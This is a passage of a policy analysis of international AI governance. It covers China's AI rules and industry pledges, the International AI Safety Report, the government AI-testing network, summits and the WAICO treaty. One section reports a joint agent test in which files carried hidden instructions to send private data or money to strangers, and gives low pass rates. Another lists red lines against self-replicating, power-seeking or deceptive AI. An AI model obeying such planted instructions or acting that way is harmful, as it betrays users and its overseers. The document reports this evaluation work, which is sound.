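Signing the commitments is voluntary, but a signatory that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public is already regulated. The Cyberspace Administration's Interim Measures of August 2023 require it to register the model and pass a security assessment. According to Zhang and colleagues, the provider has to show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable.

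A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into tests. It covers 31 categories of risk, with numerical criteria, and applies from the collection of training data to monitoring after release. Companies must also label AI-generated content. According to a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, the authorities announced in July 2026 that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information.

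The pledge and the law overlap on data protection, transparency and testing before release. A company that already has to satisfy a regulator on these points gives up little by promising the same things. The overlap also makes the pledge hard to evaluate, because a company could present a measure the law required as evidence that it was keeping its commitments.

Commitment II does seem to add to China's existing rules, because its signatories promised red-teaming before every release or update. According to ChinAI, the law professor Zhang Linghan said in an interview that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. Zhang and colleagues find that existing rules mostly address harmful content and security, and do much less to prevent catastrophes. The AIIA text does little to fill this gap because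 it has no thresholds either.

### Self-regulation or a trial run for state rules

The text describes the commitments as "industry self-regulation", and there are good reasons to take this description seriously. Companies set their own baselines, and the text contains no penalty for breaking a promise. Important developers were missing from the first list, which suggests that joining was not compulsory. Much of the content came from a pledge companies had already made abroad, so the ministry was not simply testing a draft law of its own. The companies also had their own reason to sign, since they sell models internationally and want foreign customers to trust them.

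The other reading is that the state uses such pledges to try out rules before imposing them. Singer cites a precedent from 2019 and 2020, when AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and a joint pledge that became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This is the best evidence for that reading, but it is one case, and officials may have been planning those rules anyway.

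People also move easily between work on the pledges and work for the state. Four people affiliated with CAICT, the AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security wrote a CAICT report on AI safety governance, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks, which covers largely the same subjects as Commitment I.

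Testing may be moving in the same direction. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that in July 2026, two years after CAICT and the AIIA started their benchmark, the authorities began building their own to examine problems such as data leaks and false answers. That month China's main planning agency also called for faster work on a national AI law.

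MIIT guides the AIIA, while the Cyberspace Administration, the main regulator of generative AI, runs the registration system. MIIT can turn parts of the pledge into industry standards, but the Cyberspace Administration would probably have to agree before any of it became a condition for releasing a chatbot.

On balance, the view that the commitments are a trial run for regulation is convincing for safety teams, testing and disclosure, where CAICT is already developing standards and collecting information that a regulator could use. It is much less convincing for catastrophic risks, because the companies have not promised to stop at any threshold, so the state gains no experience of how such a rule would work.

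The two readings are compatible, because companies can regulate themselves under a text that a state institute wrote and may later want to enforce. Officials also helped with the Seoul text, but most of its signatories were American companies, over which Britain and South Korea had little power. MIIT has far more influence over the companies in the AIIA. Refusing the domestic pledge would probably be harder for a large Chinese developer than staying out of Seoul would have been for an American one, even though the Chinese pledge commits companies to less.

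## The role of scientists, evaluators and civil society

Chinese and Western governments also consult scientists, evaluators and civil society groups. Scientists review the evidence on what AI can do, evaluators test models, and civil society groups such as charities, trade unions and campaigners speak for people the technology affects. Most can advise or object but not decide. The main exception is a scientific report in which scientists decide the text and governments cannot change it.

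### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to support a shared review of the science of AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. Each country present at Bletchley nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, as does the UN. The chair chooses the writers and has the final say on the report's scope and wording. If the panel cannot agree on a passage, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The report must not recommend policies.

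By contrast, member governments of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, approve the summary of each major report line by line. This is slow and can weaken the wording, but it makes the result harder for governments to disown. Bengio's writers have more freedom, but governments have less reason to feel bound by what they write.

The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists panel nominees from 29 countries, including China, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN, but none from the United States. According to Bengio, the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The report was still published, because the writers had "full discretion" and the panel gave "technical feedback only", but it had lost the backing of the country with the most leading AI developers.

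Many of the panel's experts work for governments. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* lists members for 28 countries as of July 2025, and at least 15 of these people worked for a government or public agency. The United States nominated a lawyer at the Commerce Department, and Japan nominated an executive at Sony. China nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is a state institution but not a ministry.

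Bengio and colleagues also thank 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, for reviewing the 2026 draft. No Chinese company reviewed it. The civil society list consists largely of think tanks and research institutes, but it also includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry. It contains no trade union. Bengio and colleagues considered the reviewers' comments and used them "where appropriate", so reviewers could not require changes.

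The choice of scope may have mattered more than any comment on the text. After consultations, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the previous edition had covered, to other assessments, such as that of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs. These subjects are central concerns for many rights groups and people in creative work.

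Governments do not control the report's wording, but the British state helps administer it and holds the copyright. Britain's AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

### The network of government testers

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit so that governments could study advanced models themselves. Other countries followed, and in Seoul several of them agreed to cooperate. On 21 November 2024 they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

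In their founding statement, the institutes described themselves as technical organisations that would advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks, and suggest ways to reduce harm. Experts from companies, universities and civil society attended the first meeting, according to NIST, the American standards agency. The members also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

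Two of the institutes and their network soon dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's institute replaced it with "security" in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's change of name to its members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

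*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, is less flattering. It describes the renaming of the British and American institutes as a move away from guardrails and towards technical standards and the risks of international competition. This is a fair description of American policy, but the network's work seems to have changed less than its name, perhaps because the institutes had worked on measurement from the start.

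*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the members' third joint exercise, which tested AI agents. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for hacking.

In the first set, two agents did tasks in nine languages with simulated tools, so nothing they did could cause real harm. In some tasks the user asked for something criminal, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The rest were ambiguous, for example because two people in the address book had the same name, and a safe agent would ask which one the user meant. Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and people who knew the languages checked the grades.

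UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents had a pass rate of only about 40% in English. Even the best combinations of model and risk reached only 60–70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that used conversations. These figures somewhat overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use a tool. The grading models disagreed with the human checkers on 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually more lenient.

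The institutes had good reason to care more about the method than the scores. In the hacking tests, faults in the test environment affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so some failures may have had little to do with ability. The method also matters for the thresholds that companies promised in Seoul to set, because a company that chooses how to run a test has some influence over whether its model appears to cross them.

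Seah and colleagues did not identify the models in their joint test, so customers could not use the results to choose a safer product. China's CAICT likewise withheld most model names when it published its safety ratings in 2025. The joint test included Mandarin, although no Chinese institute took part.

The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, with companies and civil society groups present, and completed its first guidance on good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the guidance as help for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. Neither companies nor the network's members have to follow it.

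### Experts at the OECD

The OECD gives outside groups a more regular and secure role than AI summits do. Business and trade unions have had official advisory committees there since 1962, and civil society and internet engineers gained similar bodies for digital policy in 2008. Their representatives can attend meetings and comment on drafts, but they have no vote on the recommendations, which member governments adopt.

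The OECD also runs a network of AI experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They work in groups on subjects such as risk and AI incidents. Similarly, an expert group supplied a draft of the 2019 recommendation, which officials then reworked.

France and Canada promoted the Global Partnership on AI as a separate attempt to bring experts and governments together, and it started in June 2020 with 15 founding members. Experts worked on subjects including responsible AI and the future of work, with support from centres in Montreal and Paris, while a council of ministers set the direction. In July 2024 the partnership merged its work with the OECD's, creating a group of 44 countries. The group does not include China, but it does include Brazil and Serbia, which both later signed the WAICO agreement.

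### Civil society at the summits

About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the Bletchley summit. They included people from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, but many other civil society groups had no place there. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter that called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that it had marginalised the communities and workers AI would affect most. Some groups met at the AI Fringe, a separate series of events in London that was open to more people but had no part in the summit's declaration.

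The Seoul summit was smaller, and its leaders met by video. Outside groups mostly commented on the companies' commitments after they were finished, although ministers promised to involve civil society in later work on risk thresholds.

France consulted much more widely before the Paris summit. In the autumn of 2024, its partners collected the views of more than 10,000 citizens and over 200 expert organisations. More than 1,000 people then attended the summit, and civil society groups organised many of the events around it. The final declaration covered inclusion, work and the environment at length, but this is weak evidence that the consultation influenced it, because the French organisers had chosen the summit's main themes before the consultation began.

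Before the New Delhi summit, India invited the public to comment on its plans and encouraged organisations around the world to hold official events. The summit had hundreds of sessions and a large exhibition. Together, these gave many more people a chance to speak than Bletchley had. But governments still negotiated the declaration, and companies made the frontier commitments.

Access widened over the four summits, but there was no similar change in who made the decisions. Inviting more groups may even have made it harder for any one of them to get ministers' attention.

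### Experts and the state in China

Foreign scientists and executives have opportunities to share their views in China. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang gave the opening speech, and speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. But national ministries and Shanghai's government organise the conference, so the state has final control over the programme.

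Chinese universities also present their own work there. Yao's team wrote its report for a forum at the 2026 conference. The report describes the UN as the main channel for AI governance and credits China with providing AI as an "international public good", both of which match the government's position. A university centre can reach these conclusions for its own reasons, but the overlap makes it hard for outsiders to tell independent advice from support for official policy.

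The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presented the revised industry commitments in 2025, is China's nearest equivalent to the Western institutes. Leading academics and former officials introduced it at an event during the Paris summit in February 2025. They included the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the governance scholar Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The association leaves most research and testing to its member institutions. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to without requiring China's government to join their network.

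Critics sometimes call bodies like these government-organised non-governmental organisations, or GONGOs. A GONGO presents itself as separate from the state, but a government created it or controls its leadership, money or work. State funding alone does not justify the label, since it would then cover many Western universities. The label also does not fit Britain's AI Security Institute, which is openly part of a ministry.

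The AIIA, the alliance behind China's company pledges, fits the definition well because a ministry guides it and a state institute runs its secretariat. The World Internet Conference also fits, since the Cyberspace Administration helped to organise it from the start and the conference's secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, is a former deputy head of that agency. CnAISDA is harder to classify because academics were prominent in creating it but many of its members are state institutions.

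There is no comparable evidence that the government created Concordia AI, the Beijing social enterprise that helped write the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, although it works closely with state-backed laboratories. It must still follow Chinese rules that give officials considerable power over independent organisations. These rules probably help explain why Chinese forums include many technical experts but few groups that campaign against government policy.

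### The World Internet Conference's AI programme

The World Internet Conference set up a committee on AI in 2024, with a programme on safety and governance. The programme's leaders are Yi Zeng, who was also China's nominee to Bengio's panel, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The programme is therefore a good place to see how much influence foreign experts have in a forum that the Chinese state sponsors.

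The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) names contributors from 44 organisations, about ten of them based outside mainland China and Hong Kong. The Chinese contributors came from companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, from universities and state institutes, and from the online services of two state media groups. The foreign ones included academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia. The list includes no trade union or human rights organisation.

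Contributors supplied material or comments, while a smaller group did the writing. Everyone in this smaller group came from a Chinese institution or from the conference itself. Bengio's report, by contrast, had writers who worked mostly in Europe and North America, and only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, came from a Chinese organisation. Its senior advisers included two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang.

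The November 2025 recommendations put the UN at the centre. They propose a platform, mandated by the General Assembly, that would coordinate AI policy, set standards and have some oversight powers. International conventions could gradually create duties for states. In an emergency, countries might jointly suspend dangerous experiments, stop a model's deployment or freeze financial flows. Richer and technically stronger countries would carry heavier responsibilities.

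The writers warned against leaving the rules to a single kind of actor, and against large technology companies capturing their regulators. They then gave each group a role:

- Governments would have the main responsibility for leading and regulating.
- International organisations would coordinate rules and review whether states keep their commitments.
- Companies would have to disclose information and accept audits.
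- Research institutions would test systems independently and advise regulators.
- Civil society and the public would express values, give feedback and monitor how policies work.

The plan is close to Xi Jinping's 2015 formula of many participants within a multilateral system. Researchers would test systems and the public could use new procedures for settling disputes, so outsiders would do more than attend, but governments would still make most of the rules. The plan also demands much more of companies than the Hiroshima code or the AIIA pledge, at least on paper. It does not explain how the United States or China would come to accept outside oversight of its developers.

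Some of the text also follows Chinese foreign policy closely. It criticises export controls and rules made by "small cliques" of countries, and praises China's proposal for a world AI organisation. It also objects that only a few countries take part in joint assessments of frontier risks, which is a reasonable criticism of the Western institutes' network.

The 2026 edition drew on a wider group, including the British Standards Institution, a UNESCO regional office and SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management. SaferAI's Malcolm Murray had also led a chapter of Bengio's report. Its institutional proposals were more cautious than those in the previous edition. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested first making existing rules, test results and emergency procedures work together while different systems of government coexist.

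They also assessed how well 24 countries, including China and the United States, had prepared for frontier risks. Most did better on institutions than on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment relies on public information, so it could miss confidential arrangements, and it is not meant as a ranking. Even so, it identifies common weaknesses, which is unusual in a forum where diplomats mostly describe principles.

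### Scientists who meet across the divide

Some scientists have tried to agree without waiting for their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China, North America and Europe, including Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Participants speak for themselves. Their first four meetings produced increasingly specific statements:

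| Meeting | What the participants called for |
| --- | --- |
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Registration of powerful models, and at least a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers |
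| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans between countries, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances before release, red lines that countries can verify, and more research on systems that are safe by design |

The Beijing red lines go further than China's company pledges and, unlike the Seoul thresholds, would be the same for every developer. But no government or company had to accept them. The statement also came from people who already worry about catastrophic risk, so it is weak evidence of what other scientists in their countries think.

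The Singapore Consensus is narrower. More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including participants from American and Chinese institutions and several leading companies, met in Singapore in April 2025. They agreed on research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. The host government's institute, Singapore AISI, has since published a second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Rivals can agree on research priorities more easily than on prohibitions because research priorities don't require anyone to give up a product.

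*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "coordination", which means agreeing on priorities, from "collaboration", which means doing research together. Collaboration is more common between universities than between governments. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

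Governments have reasons to be careful about joint safety research, which could make models more capable, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or let someone plant a flaw in shared software. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon is especially sensitive, because a good test may contain dangerous knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues therefore favour work on shared protocols and on verification, meaning ways to check claims about AI systems. Several of them, including Bengio, have been involved in the dialogues or the organisation that runs the dialogues, so they are not neutral about cooperation. But they have a useful precedent in the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for verifying nuclear tests, which helped their governments reach arms control agreements.

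## China's intergovernmental route, from the 2023 initiative to the Shanghai organization

China's government has backed the idea of an international institution for AI since October 2023. It has since published an action plan and a paper on "digital sovereignty", and in July 2026 it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with 28 other states. In the policy texts, officials repeatedly invite companies, researchers and civil society to take part, but they have not yet let any of these groups make decisions.

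### The 2023 initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting for countries involved in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative is a short list of principles, with no signatories and no institution to carry it out.

In the 2023 initiative, the Chinese government welcomes companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals to promote AI governance alongside governments and international organisations, and encourages "multiple stakeholders" to take an active part. Natorski therefore goes too far in reading the initiative as making countries the only actors in international cooperation. The Chinese text of the passage on stakeholders uses the longer, UN-style term that Xi had avoided at Wuzhen in 2015, so officials evidently had no objection to the term itself.

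Natorski's claim about who holds rights is better supported. The 2023 initiative gives countries of any size or social system an equal right to develop and use AI, and calls for developing countries to have a greater voice in governing it. Developers mostly have duties, such as making their systems easier to explain and keeping them under human control. Stakeholders can help build consensus, provided they fully respect the differences between countries' policies. This condition would make it difficult for a campaign group to use the process to challenge its own government.

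SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* traces WAICO to two of the initiative's principles: respect for national sovereignty when AI crosses borders, and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN. (SESEC is an office that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies.) In practice, the sovereignty principle means that foreign suppliers must obey the laws of each country where they sell, and that nobody should use AI to interfere in another state's affairs. This could appeal both to a small country that worries about American platforms and to a government that wants to keep out foreign criticism.

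The Chinese government also supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI, but did not propose who should have seats in it.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). The Trump administration had published an AI action plan three days earlier, with a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

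On the day of Li's speech, the conference issued China's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The version translated from Xinhua describes AI as bringing unprecedented opportunities and risks, and states that it "can also be an international public good". Most of the plan's thirteen points concern development, including computing infrastructure, data, energy use, AI in public services and help for poorer countries. The one point on safety calls for risk testing, shared information about threats and emergency response, but does not make any particular developer responsible for these measures.

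The plan opens by appealing to the same broad range of participants as the 2023 initiative. Its thirteenth point goes further and comes closest to the vocabulary of Western forums. It calls for inclusive governance in which many parties take part, on platforms that serve the public interest and involve all stakeholders. It also calls for companies from different countries to talk to one another, learn from each other's uses of AI, and cooperate on innovation, ethics and safety in particular fields, and for research institutions to set up platforms for exchange between scientists and developers.

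These are useful activities for companies and researchers, but they amount to cooperation and consultation. The plan makes the UN, where governments decide, the main channel for governing AI. The proposed platforms would meet Raymond and DeNardis's test for multistakeholder governance only if they had authority over at least some of the rules. The plan is also less demanding of companies than the Seoul commitments, because it contains no promise to publish a safety framework or hold back a dangerous model.

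### Digital sovereignty

A year later, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs stated more bluntly in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) that "State governance should not be replaced by private sector governance". The paper also objects to "small-circle governance", a common Chinese description of groups such as the G7.

The paper is mainly about cybersecurity and covers AI as part of it. China's delegation submitted it to a UN body on information security that met in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, the week after the signing in Shanghai. Delegates there discuss cyberattacks and the conduct of states, so a paper for them would naturally stress governments. Its harder tone therefore does not prove that China has gone back on the invitations in the Action Plan.

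The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) presents "digital sovereignty" as a step beyond cyber sovereignty, the older claim that each state may govern the internet within its territory. Under the new principle, every country may also choose its own path for developing AI and decide which AI technologies, products and services to use, and nobody should force it to take sides.

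This extends sovereignty from regulation to purchasing. A government that wants Chinese models or equipment could cite the principle if Washington pressed it to buy American ones. That would benefit China's technology exporters, but a country could use the same argument to reject Chinese products. The right belongs to countries, not individuals, so it would not help a Chinese user who wanted a foreign chatbot that regulators had not approved.

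On participation, the ministry's 2026 paper returns to the language of the dispute over internet governance. In the 2005 Tunis Agenda, governments called for a "multilateral, transparent and democratic" way of managing the internet, and listed those who should be fully involved: governments, companies, civil society and international organisations. The 2026 paper keeps the three adjectives but replaces the list with "the leading role of the government and participation of all stakeholders", which explicitly places governments above the other stakeholders.

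The ministry also wants global standards and a system for testing the risk levels of large AI models. This resembles the work of the Western institutes' testing network, which China has not joined. The paper does not specify who would run the tests or whether companies would have to submit their models.

### What the WAICO agreement provides

The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported in June 2026 that China was speeding up work on the organisation Li had proposed, and the signing took place in July.

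Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access to AI, and address AI's risks collectively. Only the last is mainly about safety. "Non-discriminatory" probably also refers to American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

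Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI, so it has no role in the dispute over autonomous weapons. The limit probably made it easier to bring together states that have very different military partners. The same article lists what the organisation is supposed to do:

- match members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them
- help members build up their own AI skills and resources
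- align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and share good practice
- support joint research and open-source AI
- promote global AI governance, in line with the UN's work
- cooperate with other international organisations

Nothing on the list involves inspecting an AI developer, licensing a model or setting a safety threshold. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit nuclear sites to check what a state has declared, but WAICO has no comparable task. Members could use the word "align" to justify anything from an occasional exchange of notes to a common set of technical standards.

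Magliveras suggests that WAICO could produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. That would be a large step beyond the functions listed here, which are about coordination and consensus. Members might agree to it later, but signing the agreement did not commit them to any particular rule on AI.

### Seats, observers and money

WAICO has two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council holds an annual plenary session, at which it elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The chairperson's powers will presumably depend on rules of procedure that the Council has yet to write.

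Any state may join with the Council's approval, and Magliveras finds no other criteria for membership. By SESEC's account, the Council may also grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, and set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. Companies and non-governmental organisations cannot become observers under that provision, although they may contribute money:

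| | Seat and vote in the Council | Can become an observer | Can contribute money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member states | Yes | Not needed | Yes, through annual contributions |
| Other states | No, unless they join | Yes | Yes, with the Council's approval |
| Intergovernmental organisations | No | Yes | Yes, with the Council's approval |
| Companies and individuals | No | No | Yes, with the Council's approval |

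Outside contributions must not restrict, distort or change WAICO's purposes or functions. This safeguard is sensible, but its effectiveness depends on how strictly the Council applies it. An AI company could give money to WAICO while selling its products through the matching service. The Council would then have to decide whether the company was buying influence, and some Council members might represent countries that wanted its products.

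WAICO can also earn revenue from "cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it may charge for services. The Council will base members' annual contributions on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. This system has ten classes plus a special one for the least developed countries, and the Council may adjust for a member's wealth. Magliveras finds the choice of model puzzling, but it suggests that the founders expected members with very different incomes.

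Companies are therefore likely to matter to WAICO mainly as donors, suppliers and project partners. Companies and outside researchers might also have some part in drafting through working groups, if the Council invited them. Without an invitation, a company, trade union or rights group that wanted to change WAICO's rules would have to persuade a member government.

### How the Council would vote

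Article 7, as Magliveras describes it, requires at least two thirds of all members to attend a plenary session. Those present must try to reach consensus. If they cannot "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with the support of two thirds of the members "present and voting".

Two thirds of 29 members is 19.33, so 20 states have to attend. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, the proposal needs 14 votes, because two thirds of 20 is 13.33. With three members, two have to attend. If only two do, both must vote in favour, because two thirds of two is 1.33.

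| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if every member attends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The table assumes that each member has one vote and nobody abstains. Magliveras gives lower figures, 13 votes for an organisation of 29 and one vote for an organisation of three. These would be right if one state at the meeting abstained and the Council followed the common practice of not counting abstentions. In the larger organisation, 13 of the 19 states still voting would then be enough, and in the smaller one, the only state still voting could decide alone. More abstentions in the larger organisation would bring the number below 13.

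If members fail to reach consensus, China cannot block a decision by itself. In a meeting of 20, it would need six other states to vote against the proposal too. It also cannot pass a decision alone, unless so few countries have joined that a single abstention leaves China as the only voter. This arrangement is more equal than that of the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent veto.

Formal votes may be rare, though, because members have to seek consensus first. The Secretariat's work could give China more influence than its vote does. WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai, and whoever prepares the Council's papers and manages its projects will help determine what members discuss. China's influence over the Secretariat will depend on who staffs and funds it.

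A more immediate problem is that, under Article 15, the agreement enters into force once only three states have ratified it (formally accepted it, usually after approval at home). The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from council members. Magliveras worries that two countries could end up running what is supposed to be a global organisation.

Two states would be unlikely to exclude the others for long, because WAICO would lose most of its diplomatic value. But the earliest members could write the rules of procedure, financial regulations and scale of contributions before most signatories had a vote. A signatory that cared about any of these would have good reason to ratify quickly.

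### The members so far

After the 29 signings on 16 July, eight more countries followed within about two weeks. Dominica signed on 30 July and the other seven the next day, five of them at a meeting described in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC groups the 37 by region and puts Russia in Asia:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
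| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
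| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. But on ordinary population figures, their share of the world's people is closer to 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two fifths of their combined population.

Several members also work with Western-led groups. Kenya belongs to the network of government AI testers, and Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam are in the G7's Friends Group. Serbia and Georgia are candidates to join the EU and would have to apply its AI Act if they joined. Signing in Shanghai did not oblige any of these governments to leave another forum.

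Magliveras expects the EU and some other states to stay out because they already have binding rules on AI. China has binding rules too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Rivalry with China, and doubts about an organisation that one government designed, probably matter more. India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were not among the 37 either, so reluctance was not confined to the West.

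Chinese officials call all the signatories founding members, but a signature alone does not bring the treaty into force. On 6 November 2026 the standing committee of China's legislature decided to ratify the treaty. Three days later, according to Cao and Sun, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the decision showed China's sincerity. The ministry did not name the country that became the 38th founding member.

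China was the first country to ratify the agreement, which still needed two more ratifications to enter into force. SESEC had reported that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. Apparently no one had announced another ratification, a Council meeting or a head of the Secretariat by early December.

### China's case for the organisation

Chinese officials argue that AI will affect every country but that only a few countries and companies have a real say in it. They say an organisation open to all states would correct this, especially if it also helped poorer members gain access to the technology. At the opening of the Shanghai conference on 17 July, Xi described WAICO as China's answer to a call from the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

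António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made a similar argument at the conference, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, Kazakhstan's president, thought WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI.

The complaint about existing forums is well founded. The G7 and the network of government testers are small. The G7 also invited countries to support its code of conduct, while the reporting rules excluded some of those countries' companies. In WAICO, Lesotho would presumably have the same vote as China. That vote could affect what training the organisation offers and which projects it funds, though it will not give Lesotho a frontier AI company.

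China also has a reasonable case against leaving the rules to companies. Under the Seoul commitments, each developer sets its own risk thresholds, so a country without a major developer has almost no influence over them. Even people who want a larger role for civil society could agree that a company should not have the final say on which risks the public must accept.

But open membership only makes WAICO potentially global. It has 38 founding states, the same number as the OECD, while the UN has 193 members. WAICO may still be more practical than the UN because its members want to cooperate on AI and do not have to wait for the United States to agree. Without the United States, however, it will have little influence over American developers.

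The Shanghai organization does not directly control Chinese developers. Member states could vote on a common standard, but a company such as DeepSeek would have to follow it only if a government wrote it into law. Membership could give poorer countries more influence over technology projects well before it gave them any influence over the companies that build frontier models.

Excluding companies from the Council also has a drawback, because the same rule excludes people who might challenge them. A researcher who has found a flaw in a widely used model, or a union whose members have lost work to AI, would need a government to raise the matter. Some governments would do so, but one that had bought the model itself might not.

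### What WAICO might become

Some analysts see WAICO mainly as a way to spread Chinese rules and standards. One contributor to *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, published by CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, argues that WAICO exists to normalise a Chinese alternative to rights-based governance. The contributor calls Serbia's signature a "wake-up call" for Europe but describes China's bid for leadership as more aspirational than effective so far.

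WAICO's function of aligning rules and standards supports this view, but it has not adopted any standard yet, and a Chinese proposal could fail if enough members voted against it. Serbia's signature is also weak evidence of a change in its own rules, because it still hopes to join the EU.

Another passage in the CEIAS collection warns that treating WAICO as a norm-setting body "might be the wrong starting point". WAICO may turn out to be mostly a framework for training, joint research and technology deals. SESEC lists help with AI skills and matching supply with demand as two of WAICO's three priorities, and compares the organisation to China's Belt and Road Initiative. When Guo described WAICO's work in November, he also emphasised practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, and did not mention new rules for AI developers.

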